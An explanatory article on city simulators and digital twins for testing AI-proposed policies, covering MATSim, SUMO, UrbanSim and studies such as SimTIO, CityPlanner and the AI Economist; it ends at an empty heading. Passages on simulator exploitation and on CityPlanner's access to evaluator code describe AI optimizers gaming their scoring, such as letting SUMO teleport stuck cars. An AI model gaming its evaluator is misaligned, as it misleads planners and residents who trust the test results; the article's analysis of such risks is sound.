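# Using city simulators and digital twins to test policies proposed by AI

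## How city simulators work and what testing a policy in one involves

A city simulator is a computer program that imitates part of a city's life, such as its traffic or housing market, so that people can test a change before making it in the real city. The change is usually a policy, such as a toll, a zoning rule or a tax schedule. Planners run the simulator to learn whether the policy would achieve its goal and what side effects it might have. For example, a toll might reduce traffic in one district by pushing it into the next.

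For most of the history of city simulators, people thought up the policies to be tested. AI systems now propose some of them. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that retime traffic signals, pick sites for charging stations, lay out neighbourhoods and help planners draft policies. Some of these systems use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high score. Researchers in that field use "policy" to mean the learned mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Calling that mapping a "control rule", like the one a traffic light follows, reduces confusion with the policies a city council adopts.

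### Four kinds of model

A travel-demand model estimates how people travel around a city, using the population and jobs in each zone and a map of the roads and transit lines. The classic version works in four steps. It estimates how many trips start and end in each zone, matches origins to destinations, splits the trips among cars, transit and other means, and assigns them to routes. It produces tables of trips, travel times and costs between zones. Raney and Nagel (2004) described the four-step process as the established model for transport planning, and Rakow, Kreuschner and Nagel (2024), in *Advancing the MATSim Open Berlin Scenario*, found it still in wide use.

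Many of these models handle congestion crudely. New York's official model covers 28 counties and simulates travellers' choices in some detail, but then assigns the trips to roads with a static calculation. *A validated multi-agent simulation test bed to evaluate congestion pricing policies* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a calculation leaves out the rush-hour queues that spill back along a road and make people leave home earlier. This is a serious gap when testing a toll that changes with the time of day.

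An agent-based model simulates many individual people, vehicles or firms that act by rules, and the city-wide result emerges from their interaction. The modeller supplies the individuals, the rules and the surroundings. The program records what each individual did, and an analyst can add up the records by street, hour or income group. An agent need not use AI, and the typical one is a few lines of arithmetic. A newer variety, the language-model agent, is a simulated person whose decisions are generated by a large language model.

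Land-use models deal with slower changes, such as where people live, where firms settle and what developers build. The best-known example is UrbanSim, which grew out of research that Paul Waddell led and which many American regions use for planning. It takes in data on households, jobs, buildings, zoning and protected land, plus outside forecasts of growth, and it advances one year at a time for 10 to 40 years. In each year some households and firms move and some developers build. Out come households by income, jobs by industry, dwellings, floor space, prices and rents. According to UrbanSim's documentation, most of the choices follow a standard formula, the multinomial logit:

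$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of choosing option $i$, and $V_i$ is a score for how attractive the option is, based on things like price and travel time. If one neighbourhood scores 1 and the only alternative scores 0, about 73% of households pick the first. If a new rail line raises the second neighbourhood's score to 1, households split evenly between the two.

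Travel conditions and where people choose to live affect each other, so planners often alternate between running a land-use model and a travel-demand model. MTC, the San Francisco Bay Area's regional planning agency, explains in *Bay Area UrbanSim (BAUS)* that accessibility figures from the travel model feed into the equations for property prices. The simulation can therefore show a road scheme's side effects on rents decades later, which a traffic model alone would not.

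A digital twin is a computer model of a real place or system that is kept up to date with data from it. Its inputs are maps, records and sensor readings. Tipuric, Beltran and colleagues (2026) set out the usual distinction in *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling*: a digital model has no live data link, a digital shadow receives data from the real thing, and a full twin also sends something back, such as a command to a pump. Tipuric and colleagues also report that the "digital twins" on offer to policy makers range from validated models to data dashboards to automated control systems, so a city that has bought one may not be able to test a policy with it.

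### One simulated day

MATSim, an open-source program with roots in Zurich and Berlin, is both a travel-demand model and an agent-based model. It simulates a single day repeatedly until the agents' routines stabilize (Horni, Nagel and Axhausen, 2016, *The Multi-Agent Transport Simulation MATSim*).

Modellers first build a synthetic population, a list of invented residents whose ages, jobs and homes together match the official statistics, because cities don't have records of where every resident goes. For Berlin, Rakow and colleagues started from counts of residents by age group, gender and employment status in 531 zones, and placed each invented resident in a residential building in the right zone. They matched each one with a similar respondent to a travel-diary survey and copied the activities, times and distances of that respondent's day. Because the diaries give no exact addresses, the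 team gave each invented resident five versions of the day, with different shops or workplaces at about the right distance, and tuned the choice among them to match traffic counts. For New York, He and colleagues built 8.24 million residents and added about 1.5 million people who travel in from outside.

Each agent now has a daily plan. In one example from the MATSim book, an agent leaves home by car at 7:16, follows a list of road segments to work, leaves work at 17:38 and drives home.

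Next the program runs all the plans at once. It treats every stretch of road as a queue, which makes it practical to simulate millions of travellers. A car joins the back and can leave once it has spent the time the stretch would take on an empty road, it has reached the front, and the next stretch has space. If a road can release 3,600 cars an hour and 4,500 arrive, 900 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Each road also holds a limited number of cars, so a full road blocks the one behind it and the jam spreads.

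Then comes the score. Horni and colleagues add up the value of the day's activities and the cost, in the same units, of the travel between them. The main term for an activity is

$$S_{dur} = \beta_{dur} \cdot t_{typ} \cdot \ln\left(\frac{t_{dur}}{t_0}\right)$$

where $t_{dur}$ is the time the agent spends on the activity, $t_{typ}$ is its typical length, $t_0$ is the length at which it starts to be worth anything, and $\beta_{dur}$ sets the value of time. The logarithm makes each further hour worth less than the one before. Travel subtracts points for time, distance and money, tolls included, and lateness carries a penalty of its own.

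In the book's sample settings, an extra hour of activity adds 6 points and one unit of money is worth 1 point. An hour of driving subtracts 6 points directly and another 6 through lost activity, while an hour of lateness subtracts 18. A toll of 9 therefore counts as much as 45 extra minutes of driving, or arriving at work half an hour late. These values are only illustrative. A real study has to find values that suit its own residents, because the model's predictions about a toll depend heavily on them.

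After scoring, some agents, often about 10%, copy one of their plans and change part of it, such as the departure time, the route, the means of travel or, in some set-ups, the destination. The others choose among the plans they already have, generally favouring those with high scores. When an agent has too many plans, the program normally deletes the worst. The program then simulates the same day again, and the traffic is slightly different because some agents have moved out of each other's way. The modeller stops when the average score no longer improves.

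The end state is an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own plan alone. Horni and colleagues distinguish this user equilibrium from a system optimum, the best arrangement for everyone together. The gap between the two is the economic case for a toll, since drivers who consider only their own travel ignore the delay they cause to others. The equilibrium represents a day after people have had time to adapt. The rounds of revision are a method for finding that equilibrium, and should not be taken as a forecast of the unsettled first weeks of a new scheme.

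A basic run leaves out some reactions to a policy. The sequence of activities and their preferred lengths are inputs, and Horni and colleagues consider the standard score almost certainly unsuitable for modelling added or dropped activities. An agent facing a toll can leave earlier or take the train, but it can't skip the dentist and stay at home.

Before using the model on a policy, its builders calibrate it by adjusting the parameters until the output matches observed data. They should then validate it by checking whether it is accurate enough for its intended use on data not used in calibration. A backcast is a more demanding check, in which the model starts from a past year and the builders compare its predictions with what followed. For New York, He and colleagues calibrated road speeds to within an average of 7.2% of observed speeds on freeways and 17.1% on other main roads. In validation,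 transit station counts came within 8% of the observed figures. The median difference on a selection of road counts was 29%, which is accurate enough for a broad picture but makes claims about any one street unreliable.

They then tested a toll that the Regional Plan Association, a planning organisation, had proposed for Manhattan. The simulation predicted 127,000 fewer car trips, more than twice the 59,000 that the association had estimated with a spreadsheet model. Because the simulation tracked individual agents, He and colleagues could also estimate who would lose, which the spreadsheet could not show. They estimated that the toll would leave 37.3% of people who travel within Manhattan worse off, compared with 39.9% of other travellers. In the simulation, raising the toll from $9.18 to $14 benefited travellers connected with the toll zone but lowered the total benefit for the city.

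### Traffic second by second

MATSim's queues leave out what drivers do to one another on the road. SUMO, short for Simulation of Urban Mobility, puts that back. SUMO is an open-source simulator, developed mainly at the German Aerospace Center, that moves each vehicle separately in small time steps, usually of one second. It has rules for following the car ahead, changing lanes and crossing junctions. The core of the following rule is that a driver keeps to a speed from which it is still possible to stop if the car in front brakes:

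$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \leq \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

The left side is the follower's braking distance, at speed $v$ and deceleration $b$, plus the distance it covers during a minimum time headway $\tau$. The right side is the leader's braking distance, at speed $V$ and deceleration $B$, plus the gap $g$ between the cars. Two cars travelling at 50 km/h with equal brakes and a one-second headway need a gap of about 14 metres.

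This level of detail suits questions about signal timings, turning lanes and junction layouts. But a typical SUMO study starts from a given list of trips, so it usually doesn't simulate the choice of whether to travel at all. The two approaches can also be combined. Rakow and colleagues used SUMO to work out how many cars Berlin's junctions can handle, then passed the figures to MATSim. SUMO also has a coarser mode, which *Simulation-Free Estimation of Traffic Flows from Sparse Count Data* (2026) describes as modelling vehicle movements with queues.

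SUMO's handling of stuck vehicles can distort policy tests. By default, a vehicle stuck at a junction for more than 300 seconds "teleports". According to SUMO's documentation, the program takes the vehicle off the road and puts it back on the next free stretch of its route. If there is no space, the vehicle continues along its route invisibly until there is. Without teleporting, a single gridlock could freeze an entire run, and the documentation describes gridlocks as rather common in congested scenarios. But teleporting also clears jams that would persist on a real street. One of SUMO's output formats counts the teleports, while another doesn't record vehicles while they are teleporting. An analyst who looks only at the second could credit a new signal plan with reducing congestion when the program had actually removed the stuck vehicles.

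### City twins without people

Testing a policy requires simulated people who can react to it, and most digital twins of cities have none. In *Do urban digital twins need agents?*, Marçal Russo, Dane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed staff at four Dutch municipalities. They concluded that the term "urban digital twin" currently refers to a digital representation of a city's physical assets, with the 3D models and the infrastructure to store and display them. Any simulations in it are usually of physical processes like floods, wind or heat. One of the municipalities uses its twin to check whether housing designs meet a target of eight square metres of greenery per house, which is useful but doesn't require a model of how people behave.

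Dubai launched a very large digital twin in July 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses launch of Dubai Digital Twin Platform*, it has 3D models of more than 195,000 buildings, 280,000 infrastructure assets and 330,000 public facilities, along with over 1,500 layers of geographic data. The listed applications include urban planning, asset management and rainfall simulation. The announcement mentions no model of how residents travel, choose homes or respond to prices. A planner could reasonably use such a system to predict where rainwater would collect, but would have to add a behavioural model to predict how a toll would redirect traffic.

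Several researchers think it is a mistake to leave people out of urban digital twins. Farzin Lotfi-Jam, who teaches architecture at Cornell, told Geo Week News, in *The Missing Element in Urban Digital Twins*, that when he looked through the concepts behind these twins he noticed "there's no people anywhere". Marçal Russo and colleagues want to include agent-based models in the twins. In one of their examples, a university dims its outdoor lights to save energy. A twin made of lamps and buildings could calculate the saving, but it would need simulated students, who see less of the path ahead and grow warier of strangers, to show that dimming the lights also makes people feel less safe.

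Marçal Russo and colleagues also note that a twin is meant to mirror the city in full detail, whereas a model is useful because it leaves things out. The simulated population also diverges from the real one over time. Weather forecasters correct for this by continually updating their models with new observations, but Marçal Russo and colleagues knew of no one who had done this in near real time for a model of a social system. Tipuric and colleagues, who built a prototype twin with simulated households to help a British city council target heat pumps, add that agent-based models have many parameters and are notoriously hard to calibrate and validate, which a live data stream makes harder still.

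Live data help an operator who controls traffic lights minute by minute. But policies take months or decades, as Tipuric and colleagues note, and a council deciding on a toll gains little from knowing how busy the bridge is this afternoon. The critics seem right that twins lack the model of behaviour needed to test a policy in advance. A twin with no model of drivers can't test a toll, however many sensors it has. It is less clear that the model has to be part of a twin, since a well-validated MATSim model can test a toll with no sensors attached.

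### The test as a loop

Suppose an AI system proposes a charge for driving into the city centre. The tester first runs the simulator without the charge. This run is the baseline, and for a long-term policy it has to describe the city's future without that policy. UrbanSim's users generally build the baseline from the transport plan a region has adopted or is most likely to adopt, plus the most likely assumptions about growth and land-use policy. The tester then adds the charge, changes nothing else and runs the simulator again. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the charge.

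A single pair of runs is weak evidence because these simulators use random numbers and uncertain inputs. The tester should repeat both runs with different random numbers and different assumptions about demand. Computing power is only a small obstacle for traffic models, because the system in *BigSUMO* (2026) can run hundreds of SUMO simulations in parallel on ordinary cloud machines.

Then the tester compares the results with limits on side effects. *SimTIO* (Li and Ke, 2026), for instance, lets an AI system search for ways to relieve bottlenecks but rejects any plan that adds more than 1% to delay across the network, adds more than 5% to time lost on neighbouring roads, reduces the number of vehicles served, or causes extra teleports. If no plan passes, it leaves the streets as they are. A person has to choose such limits, and should do so before seeing the results, because afterwards it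 is tempting to set them so that a favourite plan passes. A rejected proposal goes back to the AI system, often with the measurements, and the system tries again. An accepted proposal goes to officials or to a trial on real streets.

The loop can fail in three places, beginning with the model of behaviour. If simulated drivers care less about money than real ones, the test will understate how many switch to the bus and how crowded the buses become. More broadly, UrbanSim's developers acknowledge that their models assume behaviour stays fairly stable, and that if fuel prices tripled and kept rising, people would probably change how they own and use cars in ways the past data don't contain. An ambitious new policy can also change behaviour in such ways.

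The list of outcomes is another weak point. An optimizer needs a number to maximize, and that number is nearly always a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what people want, such as the reduction in vehicle delay. If nobody measures how long pedestrians wait at crossings, a signal plan can meet every limit while making them wait too long, even in a simulator that moves every pedestrian correctly. Differences between groups can also go unnoticed if nobody measures them. In the New York toll study, He and colleagues identified who would lose out because they split the population into groups and examined the results for each.

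Finally, the search for the best policy can go wrong even when the model would be good enough to judge one human proposal. An AI system may try thousands of candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Some of that score may be luck, because the option that comes out best on noisy estimates tends to be worse than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The search may also exploit an error in the simulator or its scoring, raising the score with no matching benefit in reality. This is called simulator exploitation. For example, a signal plan might hold cars at a junction until SUMO teleports them past the jam. Both problems widen the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when something developed in simulation is used in the real world, and both can get worse as the search gets more thorough.

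## AI systems that already test their proposals in a simulator

Several AI systems test their own proposals in a simulator before recommending one. The proposals include traffic signal timings, new roads, charging stations and income taxes. None of the studies below tried an AI-designed policy in a real place and compared the outcome with the simulation. The closest comparison comes from a pandemic model. Researchers checked its forecasts against later data, but only under the policies that governments actually adopted.

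### Limits on side effects in traffic plans

SimTIO, the system for relieving bottlenecks that Li and Ke presented in September 2026, has the most explicit safeguards. It first runs SUMO on the unchanged road network and scores congestion on each stretch of road, mainly from speed, density and occupancy. It then targets the ten worst stretches and keeps that list fixed, so that every plan is judged on the same stretches.

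A frozen list has a weakness, because a plan can improve the ten listed roads by pushing cars onto an eleventh. SimTIO's limits on side effects guard against this. As formulas, its conditions for accepting a plan are:

$$L_T \leq 0.99\,L_T^0, \quad D \leq 1.01\,D^0, \quad L_N \leq 1.05\,L_N^0, \quad Q \geq Q^0, \quad H \leq H^0$$

The superscript 0 marks the value on the unchanged network. $L_T$ is the total time lost on the ten target roads, which must fall by at least 1%. $D$ is the average delay per vehicle across the network. In the simulated Albany, the average trip lost 113 seconds, so the 1% limit allows about one extra second. $L_N$ is the time lost on the roads next to the targets, and $Q$ is the share of trips completed. $H$ is the number of teleports, which is included because teleports could otherwise make a plan that caused gridlock look better than it was.

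A plan must also keep every trip's start and end point, so the system can't reduce congestion by deleting trips. Among the plans that pass, SimTIO picks the one with the least time lost on the target roads.

The language model plays a small part in SimTIO. A program randomly draws three starting plans: a new signal timing, a change to a road (such as a speed limit 10% to 30% lower) and a detour for some of the drivers on one road. After simulating them, the system shows the results to the language model, which chooses up to two adjustments from a list of permitted ones. SimTIO can also combine plans in pairs. It simulates each pair as a whole, because two helpful changes can interfere with each other. SimTIO runs at most seven simulations per case.

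Li and Ke tried SimTIO on road maps of Albany, Troy, Ann Arbor, Los Angeles and Manhattan, with three random sets of trips for each, making 15 cases. Time lost at the bottlenecks fell by 9.18% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.18 percentage points. The average was 21.27% in Manhattan and 2.25% in Albany. Delay across the whole network fell by 2.78% on average, but by only 0.8% when Manhattan is excluded. SimTIO found an acceptable plan in 13 of the 15 cases and did nothing in the other two.

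A random search with the same number of simulations as SimTIO found an acceptable plan in 11 of 15 cases, and a simple heuristic that targets the worst bottleneck did so in 12. The random search reduced bottleneck delay by 9.00% and the heuristic by 9.60%, slightly more than SimTIO. Neither difference was statistically significant. The language model may help a little, but 15 cases are too few to tell.

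The limits on side effects seem to have mattered more. Only about 35% of the plans that SimTIO simulated met all the conditions. A detour or change of road layout was never the best plan, because the gains at the bottlenecks didn't make up for delay elsewhere or other violations. Those plans are the most likely to move traffic onto other streets, so within the simulation the limits caught the side effect they were designed to catch.

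The 5% limit applies to the neighbouring roads' total, so one street could get much worse if others improved. Li and Ke's instructions tell the language model to consider drivers on minor approaches who might wait too long for a green light, but no condition measures their wait. Simulated drivers also seem to keep their original routes unless the plan itself diverts them. If so, the simulation can't show drivers cutting through a residential area to avoid a lower speed limit on a main road, which real drivers might well do.

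The traffic was artificial too. For each case, Li and Ke generated 2,400 random car trips over one hour and didn't calibrate them to traffic counts. One very busy motorway lane carries about that many cars in an hour, but here they were spread over thousands of stretches of road. Li and Ke scored each winning plan on the same trips and random seed used to choose it, and they report no re-test on other trips. The winning scores may therefore be inflated by luck (the optimizer's curse), though with at most seven candidates the effect is probably modest. A re-test would have taken little extra work, since each map already had two other sets of trips. Li and Ke did not compare any result with a real city, and they say that practical use would require locally calibrated demand, verified road data and a review by the responsible agency.

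### Scores computed from a map

*CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of planning problems with a much simpler test. Its benchmark contains 5,670 problems based on maps of Chinese cities. Each covers an area about three kilometres across, where the AI system must assign uses to plots of land, add roads or choose sites for charging stations.

The system works in a folder of files, where it reads the map data, the permitted choices and the budget, then writes a plan. It runs a program called an evaluator, which returns a score and a list of broken rules, then revises the plan and tries again. When Zhang and colleagues asked a DeepSeek language model for plans without letting it run anything, fewer than 28% of its plans obeyed the rules in each of the three tasks. With access to the files and the evaluator, over 95% did in every task.

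But obeying the rules is different from having no harmful side effects. The score for a land-use plan is

$$S = 0.6R + 0.3A - 0.2\rho - V$$

where $R$ measures how well the plan supplies the required mix of land uses, $A$ is the fraction of demand it serves, $\rho$ is its cost ratio and $V$ is the sum of any penalties. A plan that supplies the full mix, serves half the demand, has a cost ratio of 1 and incurs no penalties scores 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.55.

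The evaluator calculates all this from the map, without simulating residents. Demand is a weight attached to each zone, and nobody moves house or travels differently because of the plan. The score for new roads rewards connections and shorter distances but doesn't include the traffic a road might attract. The charging-station score includes queues but treats demand for charging as given. The penalties are mostly for breaking the rules of the exercise, such as by choosing the same plot twice. Zhang and colleagues list ecological constraints among those that apply to land use, but their scoring formula has no ecological term and would not penalize a plan for raising rents or making flooding worse.

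The system can also read the evaluator's code, which helps it correct mistakes but could help it find what the evaluator fails to measure. AI systems have exploited such gaps in other experiments. The input files are read-only, so the system isn't supposed to rewrite its own test. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether any high-scoring plan exploited a flaw in the scoring.

CityPlanner had the best average score, or tied for it, in eight of the nine combinations of task and problem size, but many of its margins over conventional search methods were tiny. On medium-sized land-use problems it scored 0.459 and the best conventional method 0.456, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. On small road problems a conventional method scored much higher, 0.717 to CityPlanner's 0.609. Zhang and colleagues tested the planner fairly, on areas it had not trained on, but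 they did not test whether a higher score means a better neighbourhood or compare any plan with the results of real construction.

### Simulated people who respond to taxes

Researchers at Salesforce and Harvard built the AI Economist, which, unlike CityPlanner's evaluator, simulates people who change their behaviour in response to a policy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a tiny economy in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The agents differ in skill, so some earn more per house than others.

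The system learns at two levels. At the inner level, each agent uses reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that suits it best under the current taxes. At the outer level, a planner uses the same method to find the tax rates that work best for society once the agents have responded. The planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every simulated tax year, and the program shares the revenue equally among the agents.

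A follow-up paper with the same main title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), gives an agent's utility as

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the agent's money, $L$ is its total labour and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra money loses value. If $\eta$ were 0.5, going from 100 to 121 coins would be worth two units of labour, and the next 21 coins would be worth about 1.8. The planner's usual score is equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and productivity is based on total income.

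Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each change in the taxes changes what the agents should do. In the 2020 version, the agents first trained without taxes. The team then introduced taxes and gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%, while the planner learned alongside the agents.

The 2021 team tested the method on a simple economy in which 100 agents decide only how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived a formula for the best taxes in such an economy, and the AI Economist arrived at nearly the same tax rates and the same social welfare. This shows that the method can find the right answer when one is known, but it can't show that the larger simulation resembles a real economy.

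In the larger simulation, high earners learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates. Nobody had programmed them to do this. They did it under the AI's taxes and Saez's, but not under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise steadily with income.

Another side effect hurt agents who earned too little to pay the higher rate. When the planner raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the two least skilled agents became poorer because the most skilled agent responded by buying less wood and stone from them. A spreadsheet that calculated only who pays the tax would not have shown this. This is good evidence that a simulator with adaptive people can reveal side effects its designers didn't program, at least when the incentives resemble real ones.

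The AI-designed taxes performed well in simulation despite the avoidance. In the 2020 study, they scored 16% higher than Saez's on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which makes the product about 31% higher. In the main setting of the 2021 study, their lead over Saez's was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. But the planner had no separate limits on side effects, which counted only to the extent that they changed the agents' incomes or labour.

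The 2020 team also tried one of its tax schedules on people, who played five-minute games in groups of four for real money. The team removed trading because it couldn't design a usable trading screen, and scaled down the tax brackets because people produced less than the agents had. The AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, and significantly better on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. People also blocked each other's access to resources, which the trained agents hadn't done.

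The game is a useful check on the agents' behaviour, but neither study compared its results with a real city or national economy. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse using the tax schedule in the real economy, and in 2021 they called their results "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

### A version fitted to pandemic data

The same project also built a more realistic simulation, this time of COVID-19 policy. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. In the model, each chooses how strict its restrictions are, while a federal planner chooses direct payments of up to $55 per person per day. Stricter restrictions in the model slow infections and raise unemployment.

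The team calibrated the model on data from 2020 and then compared its forecasts with what happened from January to April 2021. The model accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment in those months, down from 80% in the calibration period, and 35% of the variation in deaths, down from 39%. The comparison tests the model only under the restrictions that states actually imposed, so it can't show what would have happened under the AI's policies, which no state adopted.

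In the simulation, the AI's policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. They led to fewer deaths, higher average unemployment and a 4.7% higher score for the country as a whole. An official who saw only the national score would miss that 18 of the 51 state-level governments didn't benefit. Those 18 didn't benefit partly because the AI planner paid out only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under the real policies.

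The results also depended heavily on the objective. Trott and colleagues scored each government's results as $\alpha H + (1-\alpha)E$, where $H$ is a health index, $E$ is an economic index and $\alpha$ is the weight on health. When they quadrupled the federal planner's weight on health relative to the economy, its payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Researchers could not determine the right weight by collecting more data on infections.

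Trott and colleagues tested whether errors in the model would overturn their conclusions. They varied how strongly restrictions affected infections and unemployment, and the AI's policies outperformed the real ones except when the changes were large. That is more than Li and Ke did for their traffic plans. But these tests couldn't account for what the model leaves out. In the model, infections never cross state lines, the public never tires of restrictions, and a policy affects everyone in a state in the same way, so it couldn't reveal whether a policy was hurting one social group in particular. The AI's policies also benefited from data that no government had in March 2020. Trott and colleagues, too, declined to endorse their policies for actual use.

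### Language models as taxpayers and voters

Some newer systems use language models to play the people, the government or both. In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model set tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months. Each household was a language-model agent with an invented age, job and savings, and decided how much to work and spend. In the long run, the tax-setting model's rates scored higher on equality times productivity than Saez's taxes, the US system or no taxes.

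Wang and colleagues also reported that unemployment stayed between 2% and 5%, while inflation was about 8%, higher than under Saez's taxes. They concluded that the gains didn't come at the cost of economic instability, which seems generous given that many central banks aim for inflation of around 2%. The sample instructions they published for the tax-setting model include data on incomes, wealth, productivity and equality, but not on inflation or unemployment, which would make it hard for the model to avoid side effects on either.

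The TaxAgent study did not compare its results with a real economy, and one of its findings conflicts with the AI Economist. The economy without taxes was the least productive in TaxAgent but always the most productive in the AI Economist. The two studies measure productivity differently, one by average wealth and the other by income. Even so, a government that relied on a single simulator could get opposite advice on whether taxes make its economy less productive, depending on which one it chose.

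*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates social media platforms to test changes to recommendations and the visibility of posts before a platform introduces them. The simulation uses language-model agents trained on data from real platforms.

Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, used language models to choose a transport policy by simulated referendum. Each of the 27 candidate policies combined one of three bus fares, one of three sales tax rates and one of three fees for drivers. A conventional travel model estimated travel times and costs under each policy. A language model then considered how the policies would affect residents' income, spending and access to places they need to reach, and cast a ranked vote on behalf of each of Chicago's 77 community areas.

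When OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated Chicago's residents, a policy with a 1% sales tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driver fee won all ten rounds. In the travel model, a 1.5% tax with the same fare and fee gave the highest total welfare. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version with a 0.5% tax won six rounds and the 1% version won four, so the preferred tax depended partly on which model simulated the residents. Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to vote as a single average Chicagoan, and the 1% version won eight of ten rounds. Simulating 77 communities added variety to the votes but barely changed which policy won.

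The method could in principle reveal that residents would reject a policy that seems good in theory, a side effect that traffic simulators ignore. The travel model also estimates how each policy affects inequality and the worst-off traveller, but Yan and colleagues didn't show the voters those figures.

Yan and colleagues calibrated the system's travel model to match transit use and budgets in Chicago and Houston. The model also came close on a measure of congestion that they hadn't used for calibration (0.74 compared with 0.77 in Chicago, and 0.77 compared with 0.79 in Houston). Those figures describe existing conditions, so they don't test the predicted effects of a new fare or fee. Yan and colleagues did not compare the votes with surveys or real ballots.

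## Why a model that fits the past can still misjudge a new policy

Yan and colleagues' model of Chicago and He and colleagues' model of New York both came close to some real measurements, which shows that a model can reproduce a city as it is. Testing a policy means predicting how the city would change under a rule it has never had, and a model that reproduces the present well can still predict that change badly.

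### Different mechanisms, same traffic counts

Consider an invented city that plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. Its planners have two models, A and B. Both match every traffic count from before the toll, and in both, 10,000 drivers respond by no longer driving into the centre. In model A, 8,000 of them reroute to the ring road and 2,000 switch to transit. In model B, 2,000 reroute and 8,000 switch to transit. Suppose that half of those who switch to transit used to take the ring road for part of their trip. The change in ring-road traffic is then

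$$\Delta R = r - \frac{s}{2}$$

where $r$ is the number of drivers who reroute and $s$ is the number who switch to transit. Model A gives 8,000 − 1,000, or 7,000 more cars. Model B gives 2,000 − 4,000, or 2,000 fewer. The ring road gets busier if more than a third of the 10,000 drivers reroute, and quieter if fewer do.

Traffic counts from before the toll can't show even the direction of the change. The models differ only in how drivers respond when driving into the centre becomes more expensive, and that had never happened, so the counts can't distinguish between them. Installing more traffic counters would only record the same situation in finer detail. The planners would learn more from a past change in parking charges, a toll in a similar city or a trial. Counts taken after a charge begins, as New York's did in 2025, can also help, but by then the charge is already affecting people.

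A simulation of Bologna shows the same problem with real data. *Evaluating Impacts of Traffic Regulations in Complex Mobility Systems Using Scenario-Based Simulations* (Burzacchi and Pistore, 2026) builds a baseline from the city's traffic sensors, cameras and vehicle records. It then simulates a €5 charge for driving in a large part of the city between 8:00 and 18:00, under different assumptions about what drivers would be willing to do. Peak traffic during charging hours fell by 19% when drivers couldn't change their departure times, but rose by 3.7% when they could change those times and couldn't switch to public transport.

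The rise probably comes from drivers who hurry in before charging starts at 8:00. Burzacchi and Pistore assume that a car spends an average of 20 minutes on the area's streets, so about three quarters of the cars there at any moment are still there five minutes later. Many early arrivals are therefore still driving in the area when charging begins. Both assumptions about drivers are deliberately extreme, and the truth presumably lies between them. The number of cars entering the area over the whole day fell under both, by 32% and 15%, so the model is more dependable on whether daily entries rise or fall than on whether peak traffic does.

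Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, explain the general problem with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks would be useless for predicting which mistakes a tired person makes. Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone who tests a new policy in a simulation is making a claim about which parts of the simulation cause the outcome, and that matching a known pattern doesn't support that claim. The modeller should say which parts stand for which real causes, then look for evidence about those causes.

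In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) show that even unlimited observational data can't certify a twin as correct unless researchers add assumptions. They call a twin correct if its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones would have under every possible course of action. Observational records cover only what happened to people under the action they took, not what would have happened to them under another. Comparing different people can mislead. For example, commuters whose employers charge for parking may drive less than others, but this may be because those employers are in places with good trains. One assumption that would address this is that the records include everything that influenced both the action people took and the outcome.

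A randomized trial can avoid this difficulty, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Cornish and colleagues' other answer is to look for proof that a twin is wrong. They build on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. In a simple case, the bounds are

$$pm \leq q \leq pm + (1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of commuters who already pay for parking, $m$ is the share of those who drive, and $q$ is the unknown share of all commuters who would drive if everyone had to pay. Suppose 20% already pay and half of them drive. Then $q$ must be between 10% and 90%, because nobody knows what the other 80% would do. A twin that predicts 5% is wrong, whatever the hidden causes may be. Twins that predict 30% and 70% both survive. If nobody has ever paid, $p$ is zero and the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the records rule out nothing. A city considering its first toll is in much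 the same position.

*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) shows in a controlled experiment that a model that fits its data well can still badly misjudge a policy. The researchers used an epidemic simulator in place of the real world, so they knew the true effect of every policy. In the simulator, people on a grid catch a disease from infected neighbours, and a lockdown stops all transmission for five time steps. The researchers trained faster models, called surrogates, to imitate the simulator. Some surrogates learned only from runs without a lockdown, and others from runs with and without one.

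In the most accurate of the three designs, the surrogate trained without lockdowns fit ordinary conditions better, with about 30% less error than the other surrogate on new runs without a lockdown. But on a test set that included lockdowns, its error was about 5.5 times as high as the other's, and in one example it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. The other two designs showed the same pattern, with error ratios of about 3 and 14. Dyer and colleagues recommend training surrogates on the policies they will be used to evaluate. That is easy with a simulator, which can run any lockdown, but a city has no records of a policy it has never tried.

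### When the rules change, so do people

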